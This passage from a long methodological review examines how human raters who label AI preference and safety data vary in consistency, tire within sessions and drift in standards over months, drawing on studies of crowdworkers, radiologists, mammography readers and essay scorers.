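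Even this figure lacks a useful baseline, which is the number of labels that would flip if Li and colleagues removed half the raters at random. They chose borderline prompts, intending 64% of them for the middle of the scale. If 55 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, two random groups of five will reach opposite majorities about 48% of the time. Repeating the draws reduces this noise, but labels near the cutoff will still be sensitive to any change in the pool of raters.

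A flipped label also isn't necessarily better. Nobody knows the correct answer for these prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

They also tested whether organizers could predict who would be inconsistent. Age, gender, education, politics, psychological measures and experience of online toxicity explained almost none of the variation in consistency among 97 raters. Li and colleagues found that such traits do predict how harmful people consider the prompts, but explain only 2.3% of the variance in scores. A questionnaire about these traits therefore can't replace measuring raters' consistency.

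### When raters change their minds

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a cleaner test of consistency over time in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

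On average, the 404 participants departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient and less consistent when the facts conflicted. The patients' positions and the order of the facts also changed, so order effects may account for some of the difference. All 404 had passed the attention checks, but another 823 people who passed did not complete enough sessions, so those who stayed may have been more consistent than the average rater.

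Some participants relied on fewer facts over time, perhaps because they were tired or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them. In the second case, their later answers would be the better guide to their values, so removing those answers as inconsistent would be a mistake. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, and recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

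They also found that models trained on a single participant's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. This doesn't show that excluding unstable people would improve a model, because the choices used for testing were unstable too. Even a perfect model of someone's values couldn't predict which option they would pick when their answers to the same question vary.

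A mathematical analysis in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests that repeating items can, under some conditions, measure a rater's quality more precisely than comparing the rater with an expert. The analysis assumes that committed raters rarely contradict themselves. The kidney experiment suggests that this assumption is safer for easy choices than for hard ones.

### When exclusion is legitimate

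Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether answers are preferences at all before debating how to combine diverse preferences. Quality control can remove minority views. In principle, consistency checks avoid this because they compare each rater's answers with one another, not with the majority's, so a rater with unusual but steady views should pass.

The organizers' own values can affect the check through their choice of items. In one PluriHarms pair, both prompts asked about objects that people use for self-injury, but only one said that the user wanted to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find that prompt less harmful, and interpreted clear departures as non-attitudes. But a rater who believes that people with bad intentions often add such reassurances might rate it as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that some of these departures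 could reflect unusual values.

Filtering out inconsistent raters can also unintentionally change the balance of views. If the more consistent raters are 13 points stricter about harm, removing the others makes the pool stricter, even though inconsistency is unrelated to demographics.

Coyne's distinction between three roles helps to settle when exclusion is acceptable. Raters may be extensions of the designers, as in the qualification tests scored against the designers' own judgments. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision counts because they represent the public, much like members of a small legislature. Coyne does not discuss consistency checks specifically, but the roles have fairly clear implications for them:

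| Role | Example from Coyne | Good reason to exclude | Bad reason to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Applies a different standard from the designers | Has different personal tastes but applies the designers' standard well |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Lacks the knowledge to tell | Disagrees with a majority that may be wrong |
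| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat words from popular songs? | Answers without reading | Holds a view that is rare in the community |
| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election? | Did not do the task | Holds an unpopular view or has changed their mind |

Inconsistent raters do a poor job of standing in for the designers or reporting facts, which is a reason to remove them. That reason is weaker when the organizers want to know what a community thinks. If a fifth of its members have no settled opinion on an issue, leaving them out would make the community look more decided than it is. When raters have the authority to decide an issue, removing them for inconsistency is hard to justify at all, since citizens don't lose their vote for changing their minds.

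Coyne calls it "self-defeat" when a project's designers want raters to represent a community but remove those who disagree with them. To avoid this, Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. A company could then test raters strictly on medication doses and recruit a representative sample for political questions. It would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality in the final model.

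Organizers who need a representative pool will still have to remove some people, such as those who submit automated answers. They should replace each person they remove with someone from the same part of the population. Otherwise, a group whose members fail the checks more often, perhaps because the instructions are in their second language, will lose influence.

### Keeping minority raters who are consistent

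Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, designed a filter for this purpose. They gave a small language model ten comments that a rater had labeled as offensive or not, and asked it to predict the same rater's other labels. If the model predicted them poorly, they treated the rater as inconsistent and removed that rater. They then combined the remaining labels separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

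At the preferred threshold, the filter kept about 70% of raters in one dataset and 55% in another. Many of the raters it flagged were not the ones flagged by CrowdTruth, an existing method that looks for raters who disagree with others. Of the raters that at least one method flagged, both flagged only 35% in the first dataset and 18% in the second.

After filtering, the language model predicted each political group's labels better than it did after CrowdTruth had removed raters. In the second dataset, its F1 score for Democrats, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.62 instead of 0.45. This improvement is expected, because the filtering used the same model to remove people whose labels it predicted poorly.

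Predictability also differs somewhat from consistency. A language model may poorly predict the ratings of someone whose views or dialect were rare in its training data, even if that person never contradicts themselves. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that such biases could affect the results, and the filter generally kept a larger share of Democrats than of the other groups. Conversely, Cleo's habit of rewarding length would be very easy to predict.

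Repeating items checks a rater's consistency without needing a model to predict their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making repeats 5% to 8% of each rater's work, with at least 20 other items in between, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That may be enough to detect someone who answers at random, but it is too few to detect small differences in consistency. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, a 95% confidence interval for their true consistency runs from about 56% to 94%. With 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%.

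Organizers can also use the repeats to remove items instead of raters. If many raters contradict themselves about greetings, organizers lose little by dropping the greetings from the training data, and they exclude nobody's views. This would be riskier for political or moral questions, where the items people answer least consistently may be the ones on which their values conflict.

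## How fatigue changes judgments within a session and across a labeling campaign

A repeated item can show that a rater's answer has changed, but not why. Suppose a rater gets 80% of planted pairs right in the first hour and 70% in the fourth. The rater may be tired or bored, or the later pairs may have been harder. The remedy depends on the cause, because a break can help a tired rater but won't make hard pairs easier.

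### Telling fatigue from other causes

| Cause | Effect on judgments | How organizers can recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Accuracy falls as work accumulates | Accuracy recovers after rest |
| Boredom | Accuracy falls because the rater stops trying | Accuracy recovers with a bonus or a new task, even without rest |
| Practice | The rater becomes faster and often more accurate | The improvement survives a break |
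| Harder items | Accuracy falls on particular items | Raters who see those items early also do badly on them |
| A shifted threshold | The rater reports fewer problems, or more | Correct reports and false alarms change together, and d′ stays the same |

If each rater sees the items in a different random order, harder items are as likely to come early as late, so their difficulty is less likely to be mistaken for fatigue. Organizers can measure accuracy at each stage by planting items of similar difficulty throughout the session. To measure the effect of rest, they can assign breaks at random and then compare the accuracy of raters who had a break with that of raters who didn't. If raters choose their own breaks, those who rest may be the ones who were already struggling. Rest also relieves boredom, so separating boredom from fatigue requires another comparison, such as with raters who change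 tasks without a break.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying or legitimate. Each saw the items in a different random order, and in each of two batches, 40 early items came back later as hidden repeats with new identifiers. One rater gave 76% of the repeated items the same label both times, and the other 84%.

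The direction of the changes helps to separate drift from noise. If labels change on 10 of 40 repeats, five changes in each direction look like noise. Nine toward "annoying" and one away from it would suggest that the rater's standard had shifted, since a split that uneven happens by chance only about 2% of the time. In this study, few labels changed to or from "annoying" on repeats, but one rater reported growing more sensitive to the phrase, and found 11.5% of recent uses annoying in the main set and 17.9% in a later one. Labeling more examples may have made this rater more sensitive rather than less.

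### A labeling campaign in Setswana

Agreement between raters can fall a long way during a project without anyone noticing. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers, label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students trained on 65 tweets, then labeled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

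Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in batch 1 to 0.60 in batch 7, a decline that the overall kappa of 0.76 doesn't show. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between batches 4 and 5. The study used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that two raters choosing among five labels agree by chance one time in five. By that formula, pairs of raters agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

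Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the students had started labeling on autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three students. Longer runs can be a sign of fatigue or boredom, but they also depend on how often a rater uses each label. If labels come in no particular order, the average run length is:

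1 / (1 − Σ p²)

The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so runs of the same label would average 1.6 tweets even if no rater were on autopilot. A rater who calls 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive would average about 1.85. The study suggests an alert when the average exceeds 1.8, which this rater would trigger however carefully they read. Organizers should compare each rater's average run with what that rater's own mix of labels would produce by chance.

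Labeling speed did not explain the decline in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by batch 6, but most of the speedup came between batches 1 and 2, when agreement was stable. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on.

Agreement was much more closely related to the time between the first and last student's labels for the same tweet:

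| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time share similar energy levels and interpretations. It is at least as plausible that the students consulted each other. The software hid their labels from each other, but they could still talk. If one student took a second longer per tweet than another, they would be more than a minute apart after about 60 tweets. Yet all three labeled 901 tweets within a minute of each other, and only 120 between a minute and an hour apart. They seem to have often sat down together and kept pace.

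If so, the early agreement may have been too high, and the later figures may be closer to how much independent raters would agree. Without the 901 tweets, kappa for the rest is about 0.68. A batch with 80% of its tweets at 0.98 and 20% at 0.68 would have a kappa of 0.92, the same as batch 1, even if the students were no more alert than they were later. The study recommends shared live sessions to raise agreement, but these could make the labels look more reliable by making them less independent.

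There are other reasons the design can't isolate fatigue. Batch 5 coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, and batch 7 overlapped with exam preparation. The students seem to have seen the tweets in much the same order, so later tweets may have been harder. Tweet length and the certainty of the language identification had little relation to agreement, but neither measures irony, which the researchers blame for much of the confusion between negative and neutral. No tweets were secretly repeated, so we can't tell whether any student's standards had changed.

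### Accuracy over a single session

Image labels allow a more direct test, because the correct answer is usually known. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small pictures into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck", with ten attention checks mixed in. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each person's accuracy on the first 100 pictures and the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 people, nine of whom passed the attention checks.

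Each picture had about 51 labels, and other people remained accurate on the same pictures, so harder items don't explain the declines. The individual curves look very different from each other:

- Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. This worker got only 6 of the 10 attention checks right, below the pass mark of 75%.
- Worker 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy around pictures 100 to 120, recovered, and got 9 of the 10 checks right. With roughly one check for every 20 pictures, a lapse this short would meet only one.
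- Worker 54 improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, and then declined and partly recovered. This worker got 8 checks right.

A sudden collapse followed by full recovery looks more like distraction than fatigue. Some of the 18 declines may also be due to chance. A rater with a steady accuracy of 95% would show a drop this large about 0.03% of the time, and one with a steady accuracy of 85% about 2% of the time. A fair test would compare the number of large declines with the number of equally large improvements.

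In any case, 18 people are only 0.7% of the total. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, also found little decline in nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They followed people who completed at least 100 tasks of the same type:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of a picture | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about pictures | 88.4% | 87.5% |
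| Checking others' questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Work counted as accurate if a majority of other workers approved it or gave the same verdict. Workers became faster with experience, and their descriptions became slightly more repetitive.

These results are reassuring about simple tasks that people can leave whenever they like. A tired worker could close the browser, and the analysis excludes anyone who gave up before 100 tasks. Hata and colleagues also measured change over each person's whole time on the task, often several weeks, so their curves would still be flat if accuracy dipped at the end of every sitting and recovered by the next.

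### Long shifts and working days

Workers with fixed schedules can't stop when they feel tired. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared four schedules for 72 people scoring spoken answers in the TOEFL, an English test. The schedules differed in hours per day and hours of continuous scoring. Of about 14,000 recordings, 5,446 already had a "true" score, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as consistency.

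Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The best results came from a six-hour day divided into three two-hour sessions. The study doesn't separate fatigue from boredom, but organizers may not need that distinction to choose a schedule.

Radiologists' work is closer to a search for subtle errors. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several experiments, including three by Krupinski and colleagues that tested people after a normal day's work. Most of the figures below are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one.

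| Task | Readers | Rested | After work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone fractures | 40 | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Lung nodules, trainees | 22 | 79% | 75% |
| Lung nodules, qualified radiologists | 22 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Major fractures in patients with multiple injuries | 20 in each group | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Bone images, after a night shift | 12 | 0.926 | 0.806 |

The AUC is equivalent to the success rate in a two-way forced choice, so the first result corresponds to a fall in d′ from 1.70 to 1.48. This means that readers became worse at discriminating, not just more or less cautious. They saw the same 60 cases before and after work, so harder cases can't explain the fall. Case difficulty would, however, confound a search for fatigue within a single reading, because all readers saw 30 easier cases first and 30 harder ones afterwards, according to *Retrospective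 Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*.

Fatigue seems to affect trainees more than experienced readers. The nodule experiment found a decline only among trainees, and *Error and discrepancy in radiology* notes that trainees also lost more accuracy in the fracture experiment. The night-shift result is the largest, but lost sleep probably contributed to it. Fatigue may reduce detection of subtle problems more than obvious ones, as the result for major fractures suggests, although that experiment compared different people instead of testing the same people twice.

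Evidence from hospitals is mixed. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study of 8,062 images in which trainees working more than ten hours made major errors in 2% of reports during the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. But *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between times of day overall, though trainees made more errors at night. Hospital data can also be misleading because patients who arrive late in a shift may have different injuries from those who arrive earlier.

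### A million mammograms

The largest studies of within-session fatigue come from breast cancer screening in England, where two specialists independently read each woman's mammograms. In a randomized trial with over a million women, half of the pairs read each batch in the same order and half in opposite orders. If attention faded, specialists reading in the same order would both be least attentive when reading the same women's mammograms, while those reading in opposite orders could catch each other's mistakes. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report no difference in cancer detection (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.06), though the batches averaged only about 35 women.

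Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data to study longer sessions. They followed 360 specialists for up to 200 women after a break of at least 20 minutes:

| Position since last break | Women called back for more tests | Average seconds per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 |
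| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 |

The specialists became faster and raised fewer false alarms. Their d′ hardly changed, but their threshold shifted, making them less willing to call a woman back. The pattern was the same for specialists who read the batches in reverse, so easier cases at the end can't explain it. It also appeared in sessions of every length, so it can't have arisen because only the quicker, less cautious specialists worked for long periods.

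In their English study, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that cancer detection did not decline. Their odds ratio is 0.998 for every five additional women, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over a session of 200 women, or 40 such steps, this compounds to about 0.92, with an interval from about 0.79 to 1.03, so the data don't exclude a moderate loss. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found 5% fewer cancers detected and 19% fewer false alarms over the first 100 cases. The English estimate implies about 4% fewer cancers detected over the same number of cases, so the two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest.

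A test setting may produce a different pattern. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which 197 radiologists cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning, so false alarms increased. Workshop readers know that no patient depends on them and that the set contains many cancers, so the English data are probably the better guide to real work.

Threshold shifts can also distort comparisons between AI models. If raters become more reluctant to flag harmful answers as a session goes on, the model tested last will look safer than the one tested first. Mixing both models' answers throughout the session prevents this. Threshold shifts have less effect when raters must choose between two answers.

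### The hypothesis of rater state bias

When fatigue makes raters guess, their choices move toward an even split. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain might instead push choices in a particular direction. For example, raters who spend hours reading about abuse or self-harm might begin to favor answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support over those that move on to advice.

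Suppose raters make a fraction f of their comparisons in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the supportive answer by δ. The overall preference for that answer then rises by f × δ. If 20% of comparisons shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and the fitted difference in reward rises by about 0.12. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would measure the shift more precisely but wouldn't remove it.

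Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration and present the idea as a hypothesis. They cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators, but direct evidence about preference raters is limited. Nobody has shown that strain changed the training data of any particular model.

The most direct prediction of this hypothesis is that raters will prefer unconditional support more strongly as they see more distressing content. Testing it requires records of who rated what and when, which developers keep private. The hypothesis would lose support if raters' choices stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and changes in instructions.

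One proposed audit, which outsiders can run, uses 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety questions. It measures features such as how soon an answer validates the user's feelings. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model. GPT-4o, not people, judged the new comparisons for that model's preference training, so the pilot can test whether the measurements work, but not whether strained human raters caused any pattern it finds.

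Developers could learn more from an experiment that randomly assigns raters to a block of distressing or neutral prompts and gives everyone the same kinds of planted pairs before and after. If only the raters given distressing prompts moved toward supportive answers, the prompts would be the likely cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that any such study needs ethical review, because it could harm raters who have experienced trauma.

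### Session length, breaks and retesting

Two hours is a reasonable upper limit for continuous rating. The best TOEFL schedule used two-hour sessions, and the mammography specialists, at their median speed, took about two hours to read 200 women's images. Comparing two long AI answers isn't much like either task and may tire people sooner. The endurance test for summary raters didn't measure whether their accuracy held up over time.

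The evidence is weaker for the compulsory breaks every 10 to 30 minutes that some cervical screening and airport security rules require. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting breast screening specialists choose when to stop, and Hata and colleagues' workers remained accurate when they had a similar choice. Organizers could set a maximum session length and let raters finish earlier without losing pay. Interactive evolution systems could likewise let tired users save a run and return later.

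Speed isn't a reliable sign of who needs a break. The Setswana students and the mammography specialists both sped up as they worked, but *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology* reports that tired radiologists in the fracture experiment looked at images for longer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people each compared ten pairs of AI answers while software tracked what they read. Longer reading times went with lower agreement, probably because people spent longer on choices they were unsure about.

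Planted pairs are a better guide, but detecting ordinary fatigue takes many of them. If raters' accuracy fell from 88.5% to 85.2% during the day, as it did in the fracture experiment, a developer would need about 1,600 planted pairs at the start of the day and another 1,600 at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Eighty raters could supply these by each judging 20 at the start and 20 at the end, so a developer can test a schedule this way.

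For individual raters, planted pairs can catch only large declines, and only if organizers keep using them. Hata and colleagues found that a worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last tasks to within 3.4 percentage points on average, and suggested fewer checks for people who start well. Fewer checks would save money on most workers but would miss a later decline in someone like worker 454, who was nearly perfect for the first 120 pictures. Short blocks of planted pairs at several points in a session would be more likely to catch a temporary lapse than single checks spaced far apart. When a rater fails a block, organizers can have someone else redo the work since the last block the rater passed, and keep the rest.

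## How raters' standards and discrimination drift over months

Unlike fatigue, a gradual change in what a rater considers a good answer doesn't go away with rest. Much of the evidence on these changes comes from educational testing, where some programs employ the same people to score essays for months or years. Most of this research concerns severity. Less of it examines changes in discrimination, which can do more damage and are harder to notice.

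### Cut-points and discrimination

*Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) separates the two kinds of change using a model that Lawrence DeCarlo had developed for essay scoring. The model assumes that every essay belongs to a "latent" quality class, one that nobody observes directly, and that there is one class for each score on the scale. A rater perceives an essay's quality with some noise and compares that perception with a personal set of cut-points.

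On a scale from 1 to 4, a rater's perceptions of the four classes center on 0, d, 2d and 3d, where d is the rater's discrimination. If d is 4, the centers are 0, 4, 8 and 12, and the natural cut-points are halfway between them, at 2, 6 and 10. An essay that the rater perceives at 6.5 gets a 3. A change in severity shifts the cut-points. If the rater becomes stricter and they rise to 3, 7 and 11, an essay perceived at 6.5 gets a 2. A change in discrimination instead changes d, which moves the centers closer together or further apart.

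For an essay in class m, counting the lowest class as 0, the formula is:

P(score of k or lower) = F(cut-point k − d · m)

F is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model, F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The model's noise has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so a d of 4 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2.

Analysts can estimate the cut-points and d without an answer key if several raters score overlapping sets of essays. For example, a rater who often gives a 4 where colleagues give a 3 probably has a low third cut-point. They then calculate the probability that each essay belongs to each class, and assign it to the most likely one. They also use these probabilities to calculate the expected share of essays classified correctly, which is Park's measure of accuracy. But because the classes come from patterns of agreement, raters with a shared bias, like Cleo and Dev, could both get a high d.

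Item response models are the main alternative. The graded response model also estimates discrimination and thresholds for each rater, but it places essays on a continuous scale and usually assumes that their quality follows a normal distribution. The many-facet Rasch model, which researchers used to correct hate-speech ratings for severity, assumes that all raters discriminate equally well, so studies that rely on it can track each rater's severity but do not estimate discrimination separately.

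### Changing severity and discrimination in a simulation

Park simulated ten raters scoring 1,080 essays on a six-point scale, with two raters for each essay. In the first three comparisons, the raters' discrimination ranged from 2 to 6, with an average of 4, and some of them shifted their cut-points by one unit between two scoring occasions. In the last comparison, discrimination itself changed. These are the shares of essays classified correctly, averaged over 100 runs:

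| Change between occasions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Six raters become more lenient | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Six raters become stricter | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| Four become stricter and five more lenient | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Average discrimination rises from 2 to 4 | 61.9% | 84.3% |

Park fitted the model separately on each occasion, so the last row can also be read in reverse. A fall in average discrimination from 4 to 2 would mean a loss of about 22 percentage points.

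Severity mattered so little partly because the shifts were small. For a rater with a d of 4, one unit is a quarter of the distance between neighboring classes. Refitting the model also re-estimated the cut-points, which corrected for most of the change. When a rater becomes lenient, the model treats that rater's 5s as weaker evidence that an essay belongs in the fifth class. Refitting cannot correct for low discrimination in the same way, because the rater's perceptions of neighboring classes overlap and the scores contain less information about which class is right.

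Organizers who use raw scores don't get this correction. The formula shows what would happen to a single rater who scores Park's mix of essays alone:

| Rater | Average score | Essays given the right score |
|---|---|---|
| d of 4, cut-points halfway between classes | 3.5 | 78% |
| Cut-points one unit lower | 3.7 | 71% |
| Cut-points two units lower | 4.0 | 52% |
| d of 2, cut-points halfway between classes | 3.5 | 51% |

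A two-unit shift in severity harms raw scores about as much as losing half of the discrimination, but it also raises the average by nearly half a point, which organizers are likely to notice. The loss of discrimination leaves the average unchanged because the scores that are too high offset those that are too low. Organizers who monitor only average scores would therefore miss that the rater now gives half the essays the wrong score.

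Data from real essays also suggest that correcting for raters' severity solves only part of the problem. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* covers five years of scoring, with two raters per essay. It estimates that half of all scores were at least 2 points away from the essay's actual score. Accounting for each rater's bias reduced this 2-point gap by only about half a point.

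### When two models disagree about the same raters

Park also analyzed a year of scores from a high school writing test, graded from 1 to 4. The test had about 13,500 examinees in an average month, and Park followed 18 raters who had worked for at least six months. The signal detection model showed a large improvement in discrimination, with the average d rising from 5.8 in January to 8.9 in December. Most of the increase came between August and September. The graded response model showed no trend in discrimination.

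More discriminating raters should classify more essays correctly, but the signal detection model's estimates of accuracy did not rise. They were lowest in June, September and October, even though average d was highest in September and October. Park did not resolve this contradiction, so it would be unwise to conclude that the raters had improved.

The essays themselves may have affected the estimates. Nearly all of them fell into the two middle classes, and the larger of these changed from the second to the third during the year. Park tested the effect of such patterns by simulating raters who didn't change at all:

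- When essays on a six-point scale became concentrated in the middle classes, the graded response model's estimates of discrimination fell by about 1.0 on average. The signal detection estimates fell by only about 0.1.
- When more essays on a four-point scale belonged to the higher classes, both models reported that the raters had become more lenient. The estimated cut-points fell by about 0.4 in the signal detection model and 0.9 in the graded response model.

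The first result is a reason to distrust the graded response model when most essays are of similar quality. But the essays were concentrated in the middle classes all year, so their similarity doesn't fully explain why the two models disagreed about the trend. The second result is a reason for caution with both models, because an improvement in the essays can look like raters becoming more generous.

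The models agreed much more closely on a teacher certification test, where Park followed 32 raters over seven administrations. Neither model showed an overall trend in severity or discrimination. Some raters became more discriminating and others less, while estimated classification accuracy stayed between 73% and 76%. Both analyses excluded raters who had worked on fewer than six occasions, so they may have missed raters who left because their scoring was getting worse.

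### Why field studies find different amounts of drift

Some field studies report substantial drift and others hardly any, partly because a group's average severity can stay the same while individual raters become harsher or more lenient. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, studied markers of a national English writing test for 14-year-olds in England. They found no significant overall drift in severity, but individual markers' severity was unstable over time. Novices, experienced markers and team leaders had similar accuracy and showed similar changes.

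*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) reports the same pattern in a much larger American program. The study compared 1,329 raters' scores with experts' scores on short written answers that organizers had hidden among the ordinary work. Across 644,670 comparisons, the average gap was about 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 2. There was no meaningful overall change over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied from day to day. The average comparison came only 16 days after a rater started on an item, so the results are better evidence about weeks than about months.

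Raters' standards can also drift too little to matter for final scores. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes a comparison of raters' scores with expert scores for the same responses, on tests taken in several US states from 2016 to 2018. Raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter about some qualities and moderately more lenient about others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

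This result is reassuring about average severity, but it doesn't show that raters were equally good at telling answers apart in all three years. A student's total also combines many answers, so opposite changes in severity partly cancel out. A developer who trains a model on individual judgments would benefit less from this averaging than a testing company that reports total scores.

Classroom observation shows much more drift. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, analyzed ratings of lessons by 458 middle school teachers over nearly two years. Raters' severity changed most during their first days of observation but continued to change throughout the study. Their standards also grew further apart. A lesson is longer and more varied than a short written answer, so raters may have had more room to interpret the scoring guide in their own ways.

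Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, found that essay raters drifted toward the group's average severity over five successive scoring periods. During scoring, they gave severity estimates to "table leaders", who interpreted them for their raters. A planned comparison with a control condition did not show that this feedback helped. Hoskens and Wilson suspected that the table leaders had contaminated the comparison. For example, a leader who had learned about drift from one group's feedback might have managed another group differently. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that feedback doesn't work.

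The studies also differ in what they count as drift. A study with thousands of scores per rater can detect a statistically significant shift that barely affects anyone's result. Park describes one such study by Congdon and McQueen, in which 16 raters scored the work of 8,285 elementary school students over seven days. The raters' severity showed statistically significant changes from day to day. Drift can therefore appear within days, but this result doesn't show that it was large enough to matter.

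When organizers adjust scores for rater severity, the age of the severity estimates may matter more than the average amount of drift. In a clinical skills exam that Park reviews, adjustments worked well within one or two months. After five or six months, the old estimates were ineffective and sometimes made the scores worse.

### Rescoring old answers

Raters' standards can drift while their average score stays stable, if the work they score changes too. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* examined this in clinical exams, where examiners scored a sequence of student performances. Ordinary scores showed no significant trend. But when researchers inserted identical videos at different points, examiners scored them about 6% lower late in the sequence than early on. The examiners had become slightly stricter, and the live performances may have improved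 over the same period.

The videos served as anchor items, which stay the same while everything else changes. Testing programs can create anchors by saving answers from one year and mixing them into the next year's work. If this year's raters score the saved answers higher than last year's raters did, they are probably more lenient.

However, the comparison can mislead if organizers select the old answers by their original scores, for example by taking equal numbers from each score category so that they can examine rare scores. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), a study from the testing organization ETS, shows that this balanced design can make stable raters appear to have drifted.

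Suppose essays can score only 1 or 2, and 80% of them deserve a 2. Raters are right 80% of the time in both years, so there is no drift. In the first year, they give a 1 to 32% of essays and a 2 to the other 68%. Half of the 1s are mistakes, but only about 6% of the 2s are. If the organizers have 100 of these essays rescored, they can expect these results:

| Essays selected | Change from 1 to 2 | Change from 2 to 1 | Share with a 2, before and after |
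|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion: 32 with a 1, 68 with a 2 | 16 | 16 | 68% and 68% |
| Balanced: 50 with a 1, 50 with a 2 | 25 | 12 | 50% and 63% |

The balanced sample contains too many essays scored 1, and many of those scores were mistakes that a second rater is likely to correct. This makes the raters seem to have become more lenient, and the apparent change would be significant at the 5% level in a standard paired test. If most essays deserved a 1 instead, the same design would make stable raters look stricter.

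Selecting essays in proportion to the original scores avoids the problem. Analysts can also use second scores from the first year, which many programs already collect to check agreement. For essays that first received a 1, they compare the scores from a second rater in the same year with the scores from raters in the new year. In the example, half of the scores in each group would be 2s, so the analysts would correctly find no drift. They repeat the comparison for essays that first received a 2 and then combine the results.

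Donoghue and Sgammato tested these methods in simulations with 50 to 1,000 rescored answers. With the usual analysis, the balanced design and a mixture of the balanced and proportional designs both produced far too many false alarms. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large US testing program, uses a similar mixture to get enough answers with rare scores. With the corrected analysis, false alarms averaged about 2% or less under every design, below the intended 5%.

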